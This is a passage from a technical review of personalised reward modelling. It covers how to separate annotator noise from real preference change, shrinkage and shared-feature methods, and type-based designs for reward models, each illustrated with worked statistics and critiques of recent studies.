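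Three-way choices can't always distinguish disagreement from indifference. A population spread evenly over all six possible rankings would pick each response a third of the time, just as an indifferent population would on that set of responses. Asking each annotator the same question repeatedly would still reveal the difference, so it is the better test when the developer can record who gave each answer.

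### Noise or change

A person who gives different answers on Monday and Friday may have changed their mind, or may have been undecided on both days. To find out, the developer can ask the question twice on each day. Let p₁ and p₂ be a person's probabilities of choosing A in two sessions. Then, averaging over people,

disagreement between sessions − disagreement within sessions = average of (p₁ − p₂)².

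If people contradict themselves 10% of the time within a session and 18% of the time between sessions, the difference of 0.08 means that a person's probability of choosing A typically changes by about 28 percentage points, since 0.28² ≈ 0.08. If the two rates are equal, the developer has found only noise. However, people remember their answer to a question from ten minutes ago better than one from last week, which lowers disagreement within sessions and makes noise look like change.

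Several sessions can also show whether the change lasts. If an annotator's preferences are drifting, their answers disagree more as the time between sessions grows. If the change is only a passing mood, Monday's answers differ from Wednesday's about as much as from those a month later.

Even when people revise a rating lastingly, what they want may not have changed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when they open an email on a related subject. Eight people used it for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them both times, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, and 32 of those changes were downward (p = 0.045).

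In interviews, participants gave reasons for such revisions. One had relied on a chatbot's answer when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and a colleague then pointed out that the policy no longer applied. The participant had the same goals as before but had learned that the answer was wrong. The later rating is probably the better one for training a chatbot. A developer who treated the difference between the two ratings as noise and averaged them would lose that information.

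The figures are weak evidence. Only one of the five scales, trust, reached statistical significance, and the 71 pairs of ratings are far from independent because they came from eight people. The second prompt also showed people the original conversation and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which may have encouraged them to revise. An unannounced repeat of the rating would avoid this.

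The same repeats can test the shared-reward assumption if the developer records people's states. Suppose the developer asks Diana and Omar the same question on two evenings when both are tired. If each gives the same answer both times but they disagree with each other, they evaluate behaviour differently in the state the developer has labelled "tired". The developer then has to describe the state in more detail or stop using one reward function for both of them.

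### Three observations and a shared rule

Testing the assumption that everyone's preferences change in the same way requires at least three observations per person. In the AI personal trainer example, half the users are energised on 90% of days and the other half on 10%, yet their data from any two days also fit a single rule shared by all users.

The third day separates these explanations. Under the shared rule, only the latest state matters, so somebody who was energised on day two has an 82% chance of being energised on day three, whatever happened on day one. With fixed types, day one still carries information about who the person is. Writing 1 for energised and 0 for tired,

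P(1 after 1, 1) = (0.9³ + 0.1³) / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.89,

P(1 after 0, 1) = (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.50.

A sample of 200 users would normally be enough to detect a difference this large. If the two halves were energised on 60% and 40% of days, the probabilities would be 54% and 50%. The developer would then need over 10,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

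The order of events provides another check. If people have fixed types and the past has no effect, energised-energised-tired, energised-tired-energised and tired-energised-energised should be equally common. In the example, each occurs 4.5% of the time. Under the shared rule, people tend to stay in the state they are in, so energised-tired-energised occurs 1.6% of the time and the other two sequences 7.4% each.

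If the developer finds 89% and 50%, then no single rule based only on the latest state fits the data. But everyone might share a rule based on the last two days, with an 89% chance of being energised after two energised days and a 50% chance after a tired day followed by an energised one. Such a rule can reproduce every three-day frequency in the population with fixed types. A fourth day of data could distinguish the two, since fixed types predict 90% after three energised days and 82% after a tired day followed by two energised ones, while the two-day rule predicts 89% for both. But a rule based on the last three days could reproduce those figures too, and the same problem recurs however many days the developer adds.

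Recording errors are another possible explanation, and probably a more common one. Suppose everyone's state follows one shared rule, staying the same from one day to the next 90% of the time, but the developer records it wrongly 10% of the time. A day recorded as energised is then followed by another about 80% of the time if the day before it was also recorded as energised, and about 60% of the time if the day before it was recorded as tired. A developer who trusted the records would conclude that people follow different rules. The repeats within a session show how noisy the measurements are, so the developer can check whether that much noise explains the result.

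### Choosing the system's actions at random

An experiment can rule out explanations that more observation cannot. Suppose the trainer books an exercise class for a randomly chosen half of its users, and the class leaves everyone who takes it energised that day. Because the trainer chose them at random, being energised that day no longer indicates which kind of person someone is.

| What is true of the population | Energised the day after, with the class | Energised the day after, without it |
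|---|---|---|
| Fixed types, no effect of the past | 50% | 50% |
| Shared rule, one day's memory | 82% | 50% |
| Shared rule, two days' memory | 70% | 50% |

The 70% is an average over two groups. Half of the people who take the class were energised the day before, so they have an 89% chance of being energised the day after, and the other half have a 50% chance. The table is based on the assumption that being energised by a class has the same later effect as being energised for any other reason. If that is doubtful, the experiment still gives the average effect of the class, which may be all the trainer needs for planning.

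An average effect doesn't show whether everyone responds alike. To find out, the developer can apply the idea of asking twice to the system's actions by nudging each person on two randomly chosen occasions when they are tired. Suppose half of the users respond like Diana (80%) and half like Omar (10%). Both nudges will work for (0.8² + 0.1²)/2 ≈ 33% of users. If everyone had the average chance of 45%, both would work for only 20%. The difference between these two figures is the variance across people in the chance that a nudge works.

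The occasions must be far enough apart for the first nudge to have worn off, and people must be in the same state each time. This test therefore doesn't work for changes that happen only once, such as conversion to a conspiracy theory. For those changes, the developer can only compare people by traits measured before the exposure, and shouldn't run the experiment at all if the change is harmful.

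### Comparing models on held-out answers

People may differ in ways too small to be worth modelling, or in ways that the available data are too thin to capture. A developer can find out by fitting models with and without personal parameters and seeing which better predicts answers that neither has seen. Three versions are useful:

1. One reward function r and one β for everybody.
2. One r for everybody and a separate β for each person.
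3. A separate r for each person.

Giving each person their own β changes how confident the predictions are, but not which option the model predicts they will choose. If the second version assigns a higher probability to the held-out answers but doesn't predict more of them correctly, people probably differ in reliability. If the third version also predicts more of them correctly, people probably differ in what they want.

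All three should use the same inputs, type of model and training answers, or the comparison will also measure differences in these. If the system will serve people next month, the developer should hold out each person's latest answers, because a random selection would hide any decline over time. As a control, the developer can shuffle which person gave which answer within each question, then fit the personal models again. Any advantage they still have does not come from differences between the people.

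People's preferences may still differ even if personal models and a pooled model predict them equally well. With 19 answers per person, personal models could predict worse than a pooled one even in a deeply divided population. The developer can check by training on 10, 20 and 40 answers per person. If the personal models improve relative to the pooled one as answers are added, the problem is too little data.

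Repeating questions also shows how much a pooled model could improve. Someone who picks their less favoured option with probability m contradicts themselves with probability 2m(1 − m), which lies between m and 2m. If people contradict themselves 20% of the time, even a perfect personal model will get between 10% and 20% of their answers wrong. A pooled model with an error rate of 19% may have little room to improve. One with an error rate of 35% has at least 15 percentage points of avoidable error, though a weak model rather than pooling could cause some of it.

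### A study of repeated moral judgements

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, collected much of the data needed for these tests. They showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependants, the years of life that a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five.

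Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients each time so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. For each scenario, they measured how often a person departed from their own more common answer. The average rate ranged from 6% to 20% across scenarios and was lowest for the two with the fewest trade-offs.

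On average, people departed from their more common answer 20% of the time, which is more than halfway to random answering. They saw each scenario 6 to 10 times, and over that many repeats, someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their more common answer only 34% to 38% of the time.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well each person's models agreed across sessions. They then split participants at the median on each measure into four groups.

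| Answers to repeated scenarios | Models from different sessions | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features at first, and on fewer over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also narrowed down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their weights between sessions |

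Keswani and colleagues propose a different explanation for each pattern. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and looked for a shortcut. People in the last group answered faster than those in the third, so they may have thought less about each case. The researchers conclude that you can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, and they recommend asking people for their reasons.

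They then tested how well AI models predicted the answers. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model had a higher error rate than the personal models in all four groups. For people unstable on both measures, personal models trained on one session also became less accurate over later questions, a trend that was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions.

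### How far the study supports its conclusions

The four groups don't show that there are four kinds of people, because splitting at the median labels half of the participants unstable on each measure, however stable they all are. The two measures are also strongly correlated (ρ = 0.65), so most participants were bound to land in the two groups where their labels match.

Much of the apparent instability in the models could come from fitting eight weights to only 60 noisy answers. If a person's weights never changed but they picked the patient they value less 32% of the time, models fitted to two of their sessions would disagree on about 28% of new comparisons, by a rough calculation that treats the features as independent and normally distributed. If the person erred only 10% of the time, the models would disagree on about 11%. Inconsistent people would therefore have less stable models even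 if nobody's preferences changed, which might explain much of the correlation.

The measure of changing weights adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only increase. A strong correlation with the session number (r = 0.74 for the last group) is therefore not evidence of change, although comparing the size of the correlation between groups is still informative. The measure of model stability is also a sum over sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted it, people who completed only three sessions would tend to look less stable than those who completed five.

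Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (ρ = −0.12). This is better evidence that something changed, because the error from fitting a model to 60 answers doesn't depend on how far apart the sessions are. But the effect is small, and the study covers less than two weeks. The rising error rates in the last group could mean that preferences moved away from what the model had learned, or that people became more careless in later sessions. Knowing how often people answered the two copies of a scenario differently within a session would help to distinguish these explanations, but the published figures combine repeats within a session with repeats across sessions.

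The comparison between pooled and personal models bears most directly on whether to pool, but it is the least conclusive. The pooled model had a higher error rate, which could come from any of several differences. It was GPT-2, an early language model that read the differences between the patients as text, while the personal models were small networks designed for structured data. It was also trained on half of everyone's answers, while each personal model was trained on 80% of one person's. In addition, six repeated scenarios made up 12 of the 60 comparisons in each session, so if the researchers split the answers at random, personal models could do well on many test questions by memorizing the person's earlier answers. To test pooling itself, the researchers could fit one of the small networks to everyone's answers and compare it with the personal versions on scenarios that people saw only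 once.

### Similar questions as a substitute for repeats

Most existing datasets contain few repeated questions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person had scored an identical prompt and response from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, and that in 14 others people had constructed a preference on the spot. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 44 don't show how common inconsistency is.

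They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so they compared ratings of similar ones. In three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

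For a score that covers each annotator, they grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and computed

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for a random set of the same person's ratings.

The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, but the abstract describes the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators.

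The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, who labelled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. According to the appendix, the label differed from that of panels drawn from everyone for 17 prompts when panels used only the consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. If there were 150 prompts, the 18.6% would match the two counts added together, and removing the inconsistent annotators would have changed the label for only about 11% of prompts.

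Neither result shows that the people with high scores were unreliable. Suppose one annotator rates every privacy prompt between 95 and 100, while another rates the mild ones 30 and the serious ones 90. The second annotator's ratings vary much more within the theme, but that annotator may just be drawing finer distinctions. Their average is also lower, so the measure could produce a link between inconsistency and leniency even without any noise in the ratings. Filtering by this measure might remove a group with different views, and the agreement among the remaining annotators would then make pooling look safer than it is. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or reweighting improves the reward model. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't rely on them to identify inconsistent annotators either.

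### What existing datasets allow

PRISM and Community Alignment, another public dataset of preferences, both identify their annotators, so developers can group answers by person. Raj drew about 19 comparisons per person from PRISM, which is enough to study a population but not to model each member. PRISM's few exact repeats arose by chance, mostly in greetings and other short exchanges, so we can learn little from them about questions that are likely to divide people. PRISM also lacks shared items, those judged by several people, which makes it hard to compare disagreement between people with disagreement within one person. MultiPref has shared items, but measuring each person's noise would also require repeats.

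The kidney study has 180 to 300 answers from each of its 404 participants, collected over several sessions with planned repeats. Of the datasets discussed here, it is the best suited to separating noise, changes in preference and lasting differences between people. But its subject is far from ordinary chatbot feedback, and nobody assigned participants to experiences that might change their preferences, so it can't fully test the shared-dynamics assumption.

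When collecting new data, the extra cost of repeated ratings can be small. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, or $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person to judge an individual's consistency. This is realistic for contractors who rate thousands of items, but it would use up nearly all the feedback from a typical PRISM participant. With occasional users, a developer can repeat one or two questions per person and estimate noise and division for the whole population, without scoring individuals.

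## Sharing part of a reward model between people

When annotators differ, a developer can use partial pooling, a compromise between one reward model for everybody and a separate one for each person. Each person's model depends partly on their own answers and partly on other people's. How much weight other people's answers should get depends on how much people differ and how much data each person has given.

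### How much weight to give a person's own data

Suppose each annotator rates n of a chatbot's replies from 0 to 100, and the developer wants to know each person's true mean, the average they would give over a very large number of replies. The true means vary around a population mean with standard deviation τ, and each person's ratings vary around their own true mean with standard deviation σ.

The average of a person's own ratings has no bias, but its squared error is σ²/n because of noise. The developer could instead use the population mean for everyone. With enough people this has almost no noise, but it is biased for anyone who isn't average, and its squared error averages τ² across people. A blend that gives weight ω to a person's own average and 1 − ω to the population mean has an expected squared error of

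ω²σ²/n + (1 − ω)²τ².

The derivative is zero when ωσ²/n = (1 − ω)τ², so the best weight is

ω = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each person's average towards the population mean. The table shows the result when true means are spread by 10 points and single ratings by 20.

| Ratings per person | Weight on own average | Error of own average | Error of population mean | Error of the blend |
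|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 11 | 100 | 10 |

If the population mean is 50 and Ana's four ratings average 70, the best estimate of her true mean is 60. With 36 ratings averaging 70, it would be 68.

The blend is best on average, but not for every person. With four ratings, its expected squared error for someone whose true mean is d points from the population mean is 25 + d²/4. For someone 30 points away, the error is 250, compared with 100 for their own average. If true means follow a normal distribution, about 8% of people would do better with their own average, and about 44%, those closest to the middle, would do better with the population mean. The developer can't tell who these people are from four noisy ratings.

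Developers also have to estimate τ and σ. They can estimate σ from the spread of each person's ratings. The variance of people's averages is τ² + σ²/n, so subtracting σ²/n leaves an estimate of τ². If the result is negative, developers set it to zero and give everyone the population mean. Small mistakes in these estimates do little harm. In the example with four ratings, overestimating τ² by half raises the error only from 50 to 52. Raj simulated 1,394 annotators and found that having to estimate the variances raised the error by about 0.2%.

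### A personal rating scale

Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), applies this formula to the way people use a rating scale. It keeps one reward model r for everybody and gives each person j a line that converts its scores into ratings:

rating = aⱼ r(x) + bⱼ + error.

The slope aⱼ is how many points person j's rating rises when r rises by one unit. The offset bⱼ is person j's rating for a response that scores zero. The developer fits a line to each person's ratings by least squares, estimates how much the true slopes and offsets vary between people, and then shrinks each slope and offset towards its population value. None of this requires retraining the reward model.

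Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants who had each given at least six ratings. The reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on pooled PRISM comparisons. The errors below are for ratings that Raj held out when fitting the lines.

| Method | Typical error, in points | Improvement on one line for all |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with no adjustment | 27.13 | None (6.3% worse) |
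| One line for everybody | 25.52 | (baseline) |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 | 7.0% |
| A separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 | 8.6% |

Most of the gain comes from giving people their own lines. Shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points, and it matters more for people with little data. Without shrinkage, separate lines only match the common line once people have given about 20 ratings, whereas with shrinkage they beat it from five. This fits the formula, which gives a person's own offset a weight of 0.51 after five ratings, based on Raj's estimates that PRISM offsets have a standard deviation of 10.8 points and ratings scatter by 23.5 points.

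With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the common line. Shrinkage with the correct variances can't do worse than pooling on average, so the likely cause is that real data violate the formula's assumptions or that PEBS estimates noise poorly when it fits a line to only three points. Raj advises using the common line until a person has given five ratings. PEBS also made predictions worse for 28% of people. If people from small groups give fewer ratings, PEBS pulls their lines more strongly toward the common line, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority annotators when decisions depend on unusual views.

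In stricter tests, the improvement falls to 7.6% when the lines are fitted to each person's earlier ratings and tested on later ones, and to 5.9% when whole conversations are held out. On the PluriHarms ratings, the improvement is 9.7%.

The method does not learn that people want different things. A personal line, like a personal β, leaves the ranking of responses unchanged as long as every slope is positive. The method picked the preferred response in 68.3% of comparisons both with and without personal lines. Omar dislikes the nudges that others enjoy, so representing him would require a negative slope. Only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope, and it was barely below zero.

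Most of the benefit comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, and shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The gain from offsets appears even if the reward model's scores are shuffled so that they carry no information, because it comes from some people giving higher ratings than others. Offsets help predict ratings, but they cancel out when the same person compares two responses. Raj reports that PEBS also improved the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood by 5.7% and attributes this to a minority of people with unusual offsets. It is hard to see how offsets could have this effect, since only the slopes affect the gap between one person's scores for two responses.

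A developer can use a short pilot to estimate the benefit of shrinkage before fitting everything. Shrinkage lowers the error from τ² under pooling to (1 − ω)τ², a reduction of ωτ². Raj's version of this formula predicted an 8.4% improvement on PRISM, close to the 8.6% observed. On MultiPref, where people choose from five ordered answers instead of giving a score, it predicted 18%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. The formula assumes roughly normal errors, which five-point answers don't have.

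Results can also depend on the reward model. PEBS helped with all three reward models tested on PRISM. But in a separate test that treated quality scores such as coherence and verbosity as annotators, it more than doubled the error in coherence scores for two of four models.

### Common features with personal weights

To represent people who rank responses differently, the developer has to let more of the model vary. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a reward function of the form

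r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers called reward features. A neural network computes the features the same way for everybody, and only the weights w_h are specific to person h. In the detail-and-warmth example, the two halves of the population share both features and differ only in their weights.

The developer trains the network and each person's weights together, choosing the values that make the recorded comparisons most probable, so nobody has to name the features in advance. This requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but nothing else about that person.

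When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only the weights. The new user first answers some comparisons. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The developer then chooses w to maximise

Σᵢ log σ(w · xᵢ).

This is ordinary logistic regression, which is easier to solve than training a network because it has no misleading local optima. It still needs some restraint when answers are few. With 10 answers and 32 features, many sets of weights reproduce every answer, and the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. A natural remedy is to apply shrinkage here too, by subtracting a penalty for departing from the average person's weights:

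Σᵢ log σ(w · xᵢ) − Σₖ (wₖ − w̄ₖ)² / (2τₖ²).

Here k indexes the features, w̄ₖ is the average weight on feature k, and τₖ is how much that weight varies between people. A user who has given no answers gets the average weights, and the penalty matters less as the user gives more answers.

Barreto and colleagues tested their design on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training examples, using a small language model (Gemma, with 2 billion parameters). They simulated annotators who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties, such as length or the number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible sets of preferences. The model learned its own features without seeing these properties. The researchers then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 simulated annotators who were not in the training data.

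With 10 answers from each new person, a model with 32 features predicted about 70% of their choices. Several alternatives did worse:

- A pooled model whose final layer was refitted to the new person did no better than the same model without refitting.
- Larger personal networks did poorly, probably because 10 answers are too few to train them.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, shown the 10 answers in their prompts, did no better than guessing. Both date from 2024, so this says little about current models.

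The first result matters for developers who want to personalise an existing pooled reward model by refitting only its last layer. If half of the annotators like warmth and half dislike it, warmth doesn't help a pooled model predict choices, so training may discard it. Refitting the last layer can't recover it, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between annotators.

The pooled model also got worse as the simulated people became more varied, while the feature model barely got worse when it had at least 32 features. When the researchers used each model to select the best of up to 40 responses, the simulated people more often preferred the feature model's selection, and that model's advantage grew with the number of responses.

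These simulations suit the design well because every simulated person's preferences were exactly a weighted sum of common properties, and they never contradicted themselves. In a second test, existing reward models, each reflecting the combined feedback of many real people, served as users. After 50 answers, the feature model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. However, the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three of these users disagreed with the majority, so the gain over all comparisons would presumably be smaller.

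### Many people or many answers from each

Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its loss on the whole population. With m people and n answers from each, the main part of the bound is proportional to

√[(W/n + B)/m].

W is the variance of the loss within a person's answers, and B is the variance of the average loss across people. Collecting more answers from the same people reduces only the W term, so some error remains however many answers each person gives. Adding more people reduces both the W and B terms.

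Suppose W is 0.09, B is 0.01, and the developer can collect 10,000 comparisons. The square root is 0.0104 with 100 people who give 100 answers each, 0.0044 with 1,000 people who give 10 each, and 0.0032 with 10,000 people who give one each. Most of the reduction comes from increasing the number of people from 100 to 1,000.

A thousand people with ten answers each would be a more sensible choice here than one answer per person, even though one answer each would be best by the bound alone. The bound describes how well the training loss represents the population, but the developer also has to learn each person's weights, and one answer is far too little for that.

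### What must be common for borrowing to help

Park and colleagues analyse the same kind of model and prove when other people's data help. They start from d numbers that a language model computes for each response, and assume that a common function reduces these to k features, where k is much smaller than d. Each person then has their own k weights. For N people who each answer n comparisons, they bound how much worse a personalised system is for its user than the best one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small regularisation term, the bound is

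C √[kM/(Nn) + k/n].

M measures how complex the model is, and C measures how poorly the compared responses cover those that a good system would give. The first term is the error from learning the common features, which everyone's Nn answers help reduce. The second is the error from learning one person's weights, which only that person's n answers help reduce.

If the common function is linear, M, the number of values the model has to learn, is roughly dk + Nk. For the 1,391 PRISM participants and LLaMA's 4,096 features, using 32 common features would cut the number of values per person from 4,096 to about 126, or to about 41 with ten times as many people. But 126 is still a lot to learn from 19 answers each. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid an error of order √(k/n), however many other people contribute.

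The result assumes that everyone's reward function is a weighted sum of the same k features. People's weights must also be spread over every direction in the k-dimensional space. If no annotator cares about warmth, for example, the model can't learn what warmth is from their answers. Without this diversity, Park and colleagues' bound for an individual doesn't improve as more people join. Disagreement between annotators, which distorts a pooled model, is therefore useful here as long as it concerns things the model can represent. The remaining, more technical assumptions are that the features are identifiable apart from rotations and that each person gives enough comparisons to estimate how the features vary together.

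With small changes, the same bound applies when the developer fits a new user's weights on frozen features. It does not cover someone whose preferences depend on something outside the common features. Suppose a blind user with a screen reader gives detail a weight of 1 and tables a weight of −2, but the model's only features are detail and warmth. At best, the model will score more detailed responses higher. If the feature differences between responses are independent and normally distributed, it scores the user's preferred response higher only 65% of the time. More answers from the user won't help because the features are frozen.

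If a user answers repeated questions consistently but the model keeps predicting their other answers badly, the shared features probably don't capture that user's preferences. The developer can then retrain the features with data from more people like that user, or give the user a separate model if they have provided enough data.

### Sorting people into types

A third design holds an entire reward model common to everyone of the same type and lets the models differ between types. The developer usually has to learn the types and their reward functions together. Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for doing so:

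1. Choose the number of types K and give each a starting reward function rₖ and a share of the population πₖ.
2. For each person, compute the probability of each type from all their answers. It is proportional to πₖ times the probability of those answers under rₖ.
3. Refit each rₖ to everyone's answers, weighting each person by their probability of being that type. Update πₖ to the average of these probabilities.
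4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Clustering is similar, except that each person belongs entirely to the type that best explains their answers. Park and colleagues describe one version that clusters people's weights on shared features and another that trains K language models by direct preference optimization. Both methods can settle on a poor grouping, so developers should try several starting points.

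A few answers can identify someone's type if the types are very different. Suppose two types are equally common, and on every question one chooses A 70% of the time and the other 30%. A developer who already knows this can assign about 97% of people to the right type using 19 answers from each person. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the developer would assign only 81% correctly. Questions on which the types agree don't help.

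Whether types are better than shrinkage depends on whether people actually fall into types. In the rating example, people's true means had a standard deviation of 10 points. This could be because half of them had a mean of 40 and half a mean of 60, or because the means followed a bell curve around 50. In the first case, a model given the two types has an error of about 45 with four ratings per person, compared with 50 for shrinkage, and about 7 with 16 ratings, compared with 20. In the second case, splitting people into a lower and an upper half and giving each half its own mean leaves an error of at least 36, however many ratings they give.

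Park and colleagues' bound for clustering has a similar term for how much people differ from others in their cluster, and this term doesn't shrink with more data. The rest of the bound falls with the fourth root of the number of answers per person, so halving it takes 16 times as many answers, compared with 4 times for personal weights. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate partly to their method of proof, so clustering may do better in practice.

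The experimental evidence is mixed. Sorting annotators into groups did worse than Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator, but a type-based method did better than PEBS in Raj's comparison on PRISM. That method, P-GenRM (2026), groups people around learned prototypes, and it reduced error by 8.1%, compared with 5.9% for PEBS, in the test that held out whole conversations. P-GenRM also needs extra computation whenever it serves a user and scores responses in its own way, so the grouping may not explain the whole difference.

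Demographic groups are a poor substitute for learned types. Raj compared PRISM participants' slopes and offsets with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

### Measured gains and costs

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of designs in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. They tested eight methods on three datasets, mostly with LLaMA-2-7B, a model from 2023.

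| Dataset | Users | Comparisons on which any users disagree | How often each user agrees with the majority | Gain from personal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | Five human annotators | 49% | 81–87% | Little |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models | 87% | 33–93% | Clear |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated people with opposed tastes | 100% | 51–59% | Largest |

The best method on all three learned a short list of numbers for each user and a common reward model that takes the list as an input. It is trained on two losses, one using the user's own list and one using a generic list that stands for any user, so everyone's data shape the common model. It beat separate models for each user by up to 6%. Separate models came second, but these users had each supplied thousands of comparisons, far more than most annotators do.

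The averages hide worse predictions for people with minority preferences. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices badly, a separate model predicted them well, and the shared model with a personal list came in between. Shrinkage helps most people by borrowing from others, but it pulls the estimate for someone far from the mean towards preferences they don't have.

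Dong and colleagues tested methods for new users on Personal-LLM, with 30, 100 and 300 comparisons per person. The most accurate was group preference optimization, which trains an extra network on many people to predict someone's preferences from a few examples. It was nearly as accurate as separate models trained on full data, but on P-SOUPS it failed to learn personal preferences at all, even with more data. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than pooling.

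Dong and colleagues also measured how personalisation affects a reward model's other abilities. They took a model that was already good at recognising safe answers and sound reasoning, trained it further on one user's preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known better answers. Performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% when the preferences came from Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS, but stayed largely stable when they came from TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human annotators.

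The experiment shows that training on an individual's preferences can damage safety, but it doesn't isolate the cause. It compared the results with the model before any further training, and training on the pooled preferences in the same datasets might also have made the model forget some of what it knew. The experiment also used a fully separate model for each person, so training could change any part of it. A design with shared features could include a safety feature with the same weight for everyone. Barreto and colleagues note that their model makes it easy to add features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality, but they did not test this.

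There is much less evidence from real people than from simulations. Raj's PRISM results are the clearest of those discussed here, and they mostly concern how people use a rating scale. Raj also cites two other evaluations of personalisation. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma et al., 2026) found that the best reward models predicted individual users' preferences 75.9% of the time. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk et al., 2025) tested whether reward models that predict choices more accurately also lead to better personalised behaviour, and found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31. If there are no ties, this means that the more accurate of two reward models led to better behaviour between 54% and 66% of the time. Developers should therefore test what the system does for its users as well as how well the reward model predicts their choices.

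### Choosing a design

A developer could also combine the designs, for example by learning common features, sorting people into types by their weights, and shrinking each person's weights towards the average for their type. The thresholds in the table are rough. The five ratings come from PRISM, while the 30 comparisons come from Barreto and colleagues' simulated people, who never contradicted themselves. Real people contradict themselves, so they will need to give more answers.

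| What the data look like | What to share | What to let vary |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator identities, or repeated questions show little lasting disagreement | The whole reward model | Nothing |
| Identities, but fewer than about five answers per person | The whole reward model, until more answers arrive | Nothing yet |
| Five or more numerical ratings per person, and people differ mainly in how they use the scale | The ranking of responses | Each person's slope and offset, with shrinkage |
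| Hundreds of varied people for training, and about 30 or more comparisons from each new user | The reward features | Each person's weights, shrunk towards the average |
| A few distinct groups, each with many members, and enough answers to tell them apart | One reward model within each type | The reward model between types |
| Thousands of comparisons per person, and strong disagreement | Safety and other agreed standards | The rest of the reward model |
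| One person answers consistently but the shared model keeps predicting them badly | Only the parts that predict this person's answers | New features, or a separate model if there are enough data |

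## Keeping a personal reward model current as the person changes

Suppose a personal reward model predicts that Ana prefers short answers, and she then picks a long one. The developer may have assigned her to the wrong type when she joined. Her preferences may have changed since then. Or the model may still be right, and this one choice was noise.

Suppose the developer gives these explanations probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 before seeing the choice. Ana would contradict the model with probability 0.8 if it has the wrong type or is out of date, and with probability 0.1 if it is still right. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of a contradiction under that explanation, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.275.

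| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a contradiction | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type from the start | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 58% |
| Ana has changed | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 15% |
| Model still right, noisy answer | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 27% |

If the developer assigned Ana the wrong type from the start, her old answers are still good evidence about her. The developer should use them to choose a new type and stop using them to fit the old type's model. If she has changed, her old answers were right at the time but should now count for less. If the choice was noise, the developer should barely change the model.

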